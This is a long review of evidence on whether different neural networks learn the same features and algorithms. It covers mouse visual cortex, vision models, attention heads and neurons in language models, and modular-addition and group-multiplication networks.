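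Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict each cell's response to any image. They used these networks to find the image that should excite a cell most, then to generate twenty more images that differed from one another as much as possible but were still predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the maximum response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. The twenty images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best one, fairly close to the prediction.

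The twenty images showed that many cells respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their patch of the visual field and to any piece of a particular texture in the other part. When Ding and colleagues built new images with this two-part structure, the cells responded at 86 per cent of the level for the original twenty, compared with 31 per cent for images that treated the whole patch as texture. For about three-quarters of cells, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. The researchers also gave the trained models artificial images made of stripes, and 99 per cent of the model cells responded most to an image containing a boundary between two regions. For more than three-quarters of these cells, the stripes were finer on one side of the boundary than on the other.

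Ding and colleagues note that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and suggest that biological and artificial vision may share the feature. The description of the network feature appeared in 2020 and the first report on the mice in 2023, so the order fits the proposed test. But Ding and colleagues searched for whatever variation the cells would tolerate and drew the parallel afterwards, rather than setting out to test a prediction. One advantage of searching without a target is that the researchers' hopes are less likely to influence what they find.

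The mouse cells also match InceptionV1's detectors less closely than their shared name suggests. InceptionV1's detectors combine inputs for fine and coarse texture in general, while the mouse cells depend on particular content. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55 per cent, and swapping in another cell's texture cut it to 74 per cent. A direct test would compare how mice and image networks respond to the same rotating stimuli. Ideally, it would also check whether the mouse cells, like the network's detectors, get their input from separate fine-texture and coarse-texture cells. The result is encouraging evidence that brains and networks use similar cues for boundaries, but it falls short of the test that Olah and colleagues described.

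### From single features to many models

Studying a family of units by hand can take months, so later work automated the search. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for units common to every model in a collection of vision models, including one that generates images. The researchers had the generator produce 1,600 images and compared the activation maps of its units with those of every other model. A generator unit and a unit in another model match if each is among the five units most similar to the other. A "Rosetta Neuron" is a generator unit together with one match in every other model. Many of these sets responded to nearly the same thing, such as edges or faces, so the researchers grouped them into concepts.

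Many mutual matches can arise by chance. In a table of random distances between two networks of 1,000 units each, an entry is a mutual nearest match if it is the smallest of the 1,999 entries in its row and column. The table has a million entries, so about 500 will be mutual nearest matches. Counting pairs that are among each other's five nearest produces more. Real distances aren't random, and requiring a match in every model makes the test stricter, but a count of such matches means little without a null baseline. Better evidence comes from using the matches. With Rosetta Neurons as a guide, the generator could turn a sketch or a cartoon into a similar image in its usual style, which would hardly work if the matched units carried unrelated information.

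*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to models of different sizes. It pairs DiT models, which generate images, with OpenCLIP models of corresponding size, which learn to match images with captions. It gives examples of matched units at four sizes, the largest with more than a billion parameters. The paired models learned different tasks, so the units they share can't be a by-product of learning to classify ImageNet.

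Other recent studies look for shared features that need not be single units. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes several vision models with a single dictionary of concepts and measures how evenly each concept is active across them. One group of concepts is about equally active in all the models, and the other is more active in some models than in others. The most important shared concepts include simple colours such as yellow and blue, but also bolts and dogs' faces without the eyes, so sharing is not limited to the early-layer features for which *Zoom In* gave evidence. However, a dictionary built for several models at once may favour concepts they have in common.

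*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 162 models. It breaks each model's representation down into interpretable dimensions, such as a property that only some objects have, and scores each dimension by how consistently it reappears in the other models. Many reappear across different designs and training objectives, and the more universal ones also agree better with brain activity and human behaviour. But the dimensions of the Taskonomy models, which learned tasks such as estimating depth from pictures of building interiors, all scored low. This suggests that whether a network learns the common features depends heavily on its training task and images.

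How similar networks are also depends on their design. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks by how strongly their activations favour one category over another on each image. Networks from the same family were much more alike than networks from different families. Although all the networks had trained on the same dataset, they were not significantly more similar to each other overall than two monkeys' brains were.

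## Do language models develop the same attention heads and neurons?

The two main kinds of parts in a transformer are neurons, which work much like the units of an image network, and attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then adds information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current token's activations. A head "attends" to the tokens that get most of the weight. Researchers have found the same types of head in many models, but they have found close counterparts in another model for only a small share of neurons. Much of this contrast arises because researchers identify heads differently from neurons.

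### How an induction circuit works

Suppose a model reads the tokens "red lamp green chair red". If it has induction heads, they make "lamp" a more likely next token, because "lamp" followed "red" earlier. This mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The activations at "lamp" now include the information that the token before it was "red".
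2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the final "red" and attends to any token that has "red" before it. That token is "lamp", so the head copies it and raises its score as the next token.

The second step uses information that the first one added, so a model with only one layer can't form this circuit. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even two that never appeared together in training.

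Researchers first found induction heads by analysing the weights of two-layer models without neurons. Weights are much harder to analyse in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the heads by their behaviour instead. In the test, a model reads the same sequence of random tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second reading, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. Since the tokens are random, phrases memorised in training can't help. However, the definition doesn't require a previous-token head or any particular weights, so heads in two models could meet it through different circuits.

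Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. At every size, models with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short period early in training, when their loss curves showed a bump. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) saw much the same in the Pythia models, which a different organisation trained. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

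This is good evidence that transformers of many sizes develop heads that behave the same way at about the same time. But induction heads, like curve detectors, may be unusually likely to recur. Trott points out that keeping track of earlier sequences is an intuitive way to predict the next token, which is what the models are trained to do. Other heads may have less obvious uses.

### What induction heads contribute

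Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the model's loss, a penalty for poor predictions, at the 50th and 500th tokens. Most of this ability developed during the same period of training as the induction heads. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They called the evidence strong and causal for small models without neurons, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones.

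In-context learning also has a narrower and more common meaning, which is performing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might list ten countries with their capitals and then give an eleventh country. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry information about which task the examples show. Some of these heads behave like induction heads, but others affect the answer similarly without showing the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

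Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task correctly. They then replaced one head's activation with its average over correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both kinds. But function-vector heads still scored highly on the induction test, at around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models.

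Because of that correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that act as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, removing heads of each kind but keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot performance no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did considerable damage. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because researchers have used the same name for two different abilities.

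Yin and Steinhardt argue that their results challenge strong versions of universality, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds had similar effects on few-shot performance. A researcher who studied only that model could correctly expect to find induction heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, but would overestimate how much they contribute to learning from examples.

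Even the term "induction head" may cover more than one kind of head. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token-level heads, which copy the next token, from concept-level heads, which copy a whole word or name. Language models often split a rare word such as "waxwing" into several tokens. A token-level head attends to the next token to copy, while a concept-level head attends to the end of the word, where information about the whole word is more likely to be.

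Feucht and colleagues found both token-level and concept-level heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and a Pythia model. Without its top token-level heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense reliably, but it could still translate words. When asked to copy a sentence, it paraphrased it. Without its concept-level heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear in the Pythia model. The two kinds of head thus have similar separate roles in models from several organisations, which is better evidence for universality than finding heads that merely pass the original test.

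### When heads form, and where

The previous-token head is the first half of the induction circuit, and Trott tested how regularly heads of this type develop. He examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. At each point, he gave the model sentences from ten English stories and computed, for every head, the average share of attention from a token to the one just before it. He then tracked the highest value in each model.

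In all four sizes, this value began to rise sharply around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depends only on the training step accounts for 95 per cent of the variation across all models and seeds. The curves of same-size models with different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of models of different sizes at 0.95. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

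These figures make the agreement look more precise than it is. Each early checkpoint comes after about twice as many steps as the one before, and the fitted curve places the onset anywhere between 512 and 2,000 steps. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off near the same point will also correlate strongly. Still, the method did not force the curves of 36 models to start rising in the same fairly narrow window.

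The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest models, the strongest previous-token head was usually in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and agreement between models of different sizes was fairly low. Trott describes the heads as systematic in "*when* but not *where*" they appear. He measured only which tokens the heads attend to, so the experiment doesn't show that they play the same role in each model's predictions.

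Tigges and colleagues looked at role more directly by tracing whole circuits through training. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, including the sentence completion about Mary, John and a drink. At the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model completes such sentences in three steps:

- Induction heads detect that one name, John, has already appeared twice.
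- A second group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from John.
- Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the end of the sentence, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of John.

Tigges and colleagues then measured how much the model's performance depended on each step at many points in training. Once the circuit had formed, the importance of each step stayed fairly stable and the model kept performing well, even though the heads carrying out the steps changed. For example, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. On another task, a head in layer 11 took over a function late in training just as a head in layer 5 was losing it.

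This stability was observed within a single training run, so by itself it isn't evidence that independently trained networks learn the same features and circuits. It shows that which head does a job can depend on circumstance even within one model, so it would be surprising if the same head did that job in separate models.

The comparison between sizes is closer to a test of universality. The same three steps were important in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the larger models also used heads that detect repeated tokens directly, which the 160-million-parameter model did not. The difference from OpenAI's GPT-2, where earlier researchers first described the circuit, was more striking. Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2's performance on this task by lowering the score of the correct name, but they helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong one.

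The Pythia models also share their training data and much of their design, so their agreement may not extend to other families. Sun and Toneva found a low similarity score between Pythia and GPT-2 models on this task, which suggests that it may not. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, could give different results.

### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons under conditions that should favour universality. They compared five GPT-2 small models trained from different random seeds, and did the same with five GPT-2 medium models. Within each group, the models had the same architecture and training data. If few neurons matched here, even fewer should match between models that differ in other ways.

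For every neuron in one model, they calculated the excess correlation, which is its best match with a real neuron minus a baseline, its best match with a random mixture of neurons:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) × Σₘ ( maxⱼ rᵢⱼ − maxⱼ r̄ᵢⱼ )

Here M is the set of the other four models, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of model m, and r̄ᵢⱼ is neuron i's correlation with mixture j.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) had an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia model is close in size to GPT-2 small but has about the same share as the much larger GPT-2 medium.

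The few universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. A neuron with a good match in one seed usually has good matches in the other seeds, at a similar depth. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons appear early in training and tend to last. The share of neurons above the same threshold was already 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through training, and it had grown by only about one percentage point at the three-quarter mark. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

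After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. The main families are:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one, such as whether it contains a comma |
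| Position | How far into the text the current token is |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada or text that isn't in English |

Unigram neurons are the most common. Alphabet neurons, a subclass of them, pass the threshold for 18 of the 26 letters. Many of these features are simple properties of the text, which matches the evidence from image networks that early and simple features recur most readily. But semantic neurons are probably undercounted, because it is much harder to test automatically whether a passage is about a particular subject than whether a token contains a digit.

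Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years, while suppression neurons lower them. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers, until suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Models can therefore have similar mixes of neuron types at similar depths even when few individual neurons match closely.

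### Neurons that respond to several things

The 1 to 5 per cent figure may underestimate how many features the models share, because many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Two models could have exactly the same features but combine them differently in their neurons.

Suppose that a neuron in one model responds to French text and to dates, while a neuron in another responds to French text and to chemical names. If the three features are independent, equally common and equally strong, the two neurons correlate at only 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline then puts the pair below the 0.5 threshold for a match, even though both models represent French text. A neuron that responded only to French text would correlate with the first neuron at about 0.71, but a baseline above 0.21 would still rule out a match.

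Consistent with this explanation, most non-universal neurons have activations close to a normal, bell-shaped distribution, as one would expect from adding up many unrelated influences. That doesn't prove that other models have the same influences in different mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are not the right unit for analysing most of what a network does, and suggest repeating the comparison with features from sparse autoencoders. Their result is therefore best read as a limit on how often models give the same feature its own neuron, rather than as the share of features they have in common.

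### Why heads look more universal than neurons

The studies of heads and neurons tested different things. Olsson and colleagues defined a behaviour and checked whether each model had at least one head that shows it. Most of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads could therefore be unique to it without affecting the finding that it has induction heads. Gurnee and colleagues measured what share of all the neurons in a model had a close match in other models.

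Neurons look much more universal under the looser standard. For most letters of the alphabet, the model trained from each seed has a neuron that responds to that letter, and both GPT-2 and Pythia have suppression neurons near the end of the network. For a fair comparison, researchers also have to apply the stricter standard to heads.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across training runs for 26 model configurations. They trained each smaller configuration from 50 seeds and each 12-layer configuration from five. For each head, they recorded how much attention every token in a prompt gives to every other token. They compared this table of weights with the tables for all the heads in the same layer of another seed, kept the highest similarity, and averaged it over the seeds. A score of 1 means every seed has a head with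 exactly the same attention pattern.

In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop was larger in deeper models. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads of the deeper models much more alike while barely changing how well the models predicted text. How universal the heads are therefore depends partly on a training setting that has little to do with the task.

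A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because Bali and colleagues don't subtract a chance baseline comparable to the one for neurons. Any two heads' attention tables have some similarity because the first token can attend only to itself. On a five-token prompt, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token still get a similarity of 0.2. On a 50-token prompt, they get only 0.02. This may explain a small part of why heads look less stable on longer prompts.

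A bigger problem is that heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours within the same model. A head there can find a good match in another seed simply because many of the candidates are alike. Heads in the middle layers are the most distinctive, so a close match is harder to find and more informative. The dip in match quality in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect how varied the heads are rather than how unreliably training produces them. A baseline of the similarity between different heads in the same layer would help to separate these two explanations.

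Despite these doubts, the study shows that the contrast between heads and neurons partly results from the methods used. When researchers match heads by activity, some recur almost exactly across models and others only loosely. The scores for heads and neurons still can't be compared directly, because the two studies use different measures and only one subtracts a baseline.

Comparisons of larger models rarely use several seeds, because training a large model repeatedly is expensive. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 open models from 38 families, with up to 117 billion parameters. It treats heads in different models as having no one-to-one correspondence and tests whether the models give similar amounts of attention to the same tokens overall. Each model's attention profile agreed with the consensus of the others at 0.87 on the same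 document, but at only 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document, so the agreement isn't just a general pattern such as attending to the start of every text. This control is much better than the head-matching study's, and the models are far larger and more varied. But models could give the same tokens similar attention overall while dividing the work among their heads quite differently, so the result supports a shared pattern of attention and leaves open whether the models share circuits.

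## Do networks trained on one exact task find the same algorithm?

It is hard to tell whether two language models predict the next word of a text by the same method, because nobody can list all the possible methods. Small mathematical tasks avoid this problem. If a network learns to add two numbers modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Researchers can test the network on all of them, and they can use known mathematics to work out in advance what a solution might contain. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this lets them compare a network with a known ground truth instead of only with another network. The networks in these studies also answer all or nearly all questions correctly, so the differences between them are in method rather than accuracy.

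### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two methods that networks use for modular addition. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. For addition modulo 12 the numbers are 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. The two methods work out 8 + 6 as follows:

- The Clock method adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and the number at 60 degrees is 2.
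- The Pizza method averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that direction gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, directly opposite the midpoint for 8 + 6, and doubling 30 also gives 60. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which give the method its name.

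A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles, it has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The Pizza method doesn't need this multiplication. Averaging takes only addition, and absolute values are enough to double an angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units can produce an absolute value, because one outputs x when x is positive and the other outputs −x when x is negative.

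The network then gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a + b are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Four sums with the answer 2 show the effect:

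| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails for opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some pairs are close to opposite, and their answers get very low scores.

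Networks overcome this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k places on from the one before, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a Pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

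### When networks switch methods

Nanda and colleagues had earlier found the Clock method in a small transformer. Zhong and colleagues trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59, one of them with its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The fixed-attention network's scores depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With one circle isolated at a time, that formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

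They also measured how the scores respond to a small change in either number's coordinates. If a network averages the two points, moving either one has the same effect, whereas if it multiplies them, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the standard one, so the networks appeared to reach the same answers in different ways.

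To find out what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, which blends fixed attention (a rate of 0) with learned attention (a rate of 1). As the rate rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only at higher attention rates. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention provides the multiplication that the Clock method needs, while extra width mostly strengthens the other layers, which can compute absolute values more easily than products. Some networks near the boundary between the two methods may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

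Even together, these two methods cover only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers, 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the other networks may have had slightly imperfect ones. But others placed the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks' methods for later.

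These results count against the idea that a task determines the algorithm. They are weaker evidence against strong universality, because it covers only networks trained in similar ways, and learned and fixed attention are different designs. The case against strong universality depends more on networks that share a design and differ only in their random seed.

### One recipe with different ingredients

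Chughtai and colleagues studied modular addition as one of a large family of tasks, each based on a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers in modular addition form one group. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

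A matrix representation of a group assigns each element a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the tables of two elements gives the table of their combination. In addition modulo 12, for example, the table for the number t can describe a rotation by 30t degrees. Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations, called irreducible, that combine to form all the others. S5 has six, plus a trivial one that assigns 1 to every element. Researchers can therefore list in advance the features a network might learn.

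Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks combine elements a and b in three steps. Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and the examples again use 8 + 6 modulo 12.

1. Convert the inputs into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). These are rotations by 240 and 180 degrees.
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined element. This is a rotation by 420 degrees, or 60.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and use the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, as the score. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the answer 2 leaves no rotation and scores 2, while the answer 3 leaves a rotation by 30 degrees and scores 1.73.

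The trace is highest for the identity matrix, so the correct answer gets the highest score in any group. The three steps are a general form of the Clock method for modular addition.

They first analysed one network trained on S5, which used two of the six matrix representations. The "sign" representation is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the reordering and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices. Scores calculated from these two alone explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and replacing the network's scores with this approximation lowered its loss by 70 per cent. Removing the part of the activations that corresponds to the standard matrix of the product made the network worse than random guessing. These results show that the parts described by the algorithm matter a great deal, but not that the network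 literally multiplies matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis for seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and three groups of reorderings. In every case they found the terms that their algorithm predicts, which they took as evidence for weak universality.

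The matrix representations a network learned varied with the seed. Across 50 seeds, most S5 networks learned two, usually the sign and standard representations, but some learned more. Three others appeared less often, and no network learned the largest. The order in which networks learned them also varied, and transformers consistently learned fewer than the simpler networks did. Chughtai and colleagues therefore rejected strong universality.

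Addition modulo 113 has 56 possible frequencies, because a circle with frequency k is a mirror image of one with frequency 113 − k. A network that uses five of them could use any of 3,819,816 combinations. If two networks' combinations were random, they would share about 0.45 frequencies on average (25/56).

Part of this variety is superficial. Since 113 is prime, renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other, and nothing in the task favours one of them, so the choice between single frequencies is rather like the arbitrary order of units in a layer. But renumbering can turn each set of five frequencies into only 55 others, which leaves 68,211 sets that differ more substantially. The six matrix representations of S5 also differ in ways that renumbering can't remove, such as their size, so networks trained on S5 provide better evidence against strong universality.

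### Two explanations of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and on the reorderings of six objects, but reached a different conclusion. ("Grokking" is the tendency of such networks to memorise their training examples long before they learn the general rule.) They argue that a typical neuron helps determine one fact about the combined reordering, such as whether it moves the object in place 1 to place 5.

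For that to happen, the first reordering has to move the object from place 1 to some intermediate place, and the second has to move it from there to place 5. A neuron can check whether the intermediate places match by assigning each place a value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5. The first reordering contributes the value of the place where it leaves the object, with the sign reversed. The second contributes the value of the place from which it fills place 5.

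Suppose the first reordering moves the object to place 4, which contributes 2 to the sum. If the second reordering fills place 5 from place 4, it contributes −2, and the sum is 0. If it fills place 5 from place 2 instead, it contributes 2 and the sum is 4, so the neuron fires, which rules out the move from place 1 to place 5. A mismatch can also make the sum negative, and a ReLU neuron outputs 0 then too, so the network needs more neurons with other signs. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing which apply is enough to identify any reordering.

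The 24 reorderings that make a particular move form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Stander and colleagues found that over 99 per cent of neurons in 228 networks responded at least somewhat alike to members of the same coset, and most responded almost identically. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

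Stander and colleagues then altered the networks to test predictions of the coset account. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which should prevent matching numbers from cancelling, accuracy fell to 0 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both signs, which preserves the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then respond to every mismatch, whether the sum was positive or negative. The loss did fall, and they note that the matrix algorithm does not predict this.

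They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Yet most of the evidence in *A Toy Model of Universality* would also be expected if the networks used cosets. For example, the trace of the standard representation of S5 equals the number of objects that a reordering leaves in place, minus one. A network that counts the places where the combined reordering agrees with a possible answer will therefore give the same scores, apart from a constant, as one that computes the trace. Even a close fit to the output scores can't show which procedure a network uses.

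Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the competing explanations more strictly. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They start from an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, a program calculates the margin by which this network scores the right answer above any other, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the possible error, the real network must also be right.

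They trained 100 networks on S5. For every network, the accuracy they could guarantee from the coset explanation was 0 per cent. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it doesn't specify how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

Wu and colleagues combine the two earlier explanations. The matrices of the standard representation move five evenly spaced points in four dimensions among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for an input have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions, meaning that they come from a single matrix representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier papers had therefore identified real properties of individual neurons, but neither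 had fully described how the neurons work together.

For 45 of the 100 networks, this explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. Networks with one kind of departure had a higher loss and larger weights, so they may have learned a worse solution.

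This complicates the case for weak universality. All 100 networks had both neuron-level properties, but only about half demonstrably combined their neurons in the same way. A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, though, because there is no standard way to turn an informal account into a proof. Wu and colleagues say this caveat also applies to the coset explanation. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that can't be using the coset method and got similar results, so the original experiments are less decisive than they first appear.

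The new explanation also makes the choice of matrix representations look less arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the other one needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations listed, networks more often learn those with smaller sets of points. This makes it possible to predict which outcomes will be more common, though not exactly what a given seed will produce.

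### Why the networks use waves

In nearly all accounts of modular addition, the networks turn numbers into waves, the cosines and sines that place them on a circle. Waves suit the task because adding a fixed amount to a number shifts its wave without changing the frequency, so a network can handle each frequency separately.

Wu and colleagues cite a more precise result, which Depen Morwani and others proved for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs instead of using ReLU. A network's margin is the gap between the score it gives the right answer and the highest score it gives a wrong one. The network with the largest margin must have the wave-like features that Chughtai and colleagues observed, or their equivalents in other groups. The proof identifies the best solution by this one measure, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach it or that the result holds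 for other designs.

In modular addition the largest margin requires every frequency, whereas the transformers that researchers have examined usually learn only a handful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for why so few are enough. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for addition modulo n, and scores each answer by adding up the Clock scores for all of them. With probability at least ρ, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score, provided that

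m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a margin of 10 per cent and a probability of 95 per cent, the right-hand side is about 5.7, so six frequencies are enough. Because the requirement grows with the logarithm of n, a modulus a thousand times larger needs only twelve. The researchers counted the frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli, and the number grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (the table that converts each number into coordinates) learned all the frequencies. The researchers say they don't know why an embedding or a second hidden layer makes such a difference.

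### One algorithm at a higher level

The same paper argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem allows a number to be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only 10 belongs to both.

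A frequency can group numbers the way a remainder does. On a circle with frequency 11 modulo 66, numbers six apart land on the same point, so a neuron that uses this circle responds identically to them. These numbers form a coset. Since 67 is prime, no two numbers land on the same point of any circle modulo 67, but a neuron still responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle. The paper calls a run of these neighbours an approximate coset. According to the paper, each frequency narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and the network combines several frequencies to find the answer.

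The main theorem assumes "simple" neurons, each of which adds a wave in the first number to a wave of the same frequency in the second. Under this assumption, a first-layer neuron fires only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, and later neurons fire on combinations of approximate cosets. This follows fairly directly from the shape of a wave, which is positive over a continuous stretch of the circle. The definition also places no real limit on how long an approximate coset can be. Most of the support for the algorithm therefore has to come from evidence that real neurons are simple.

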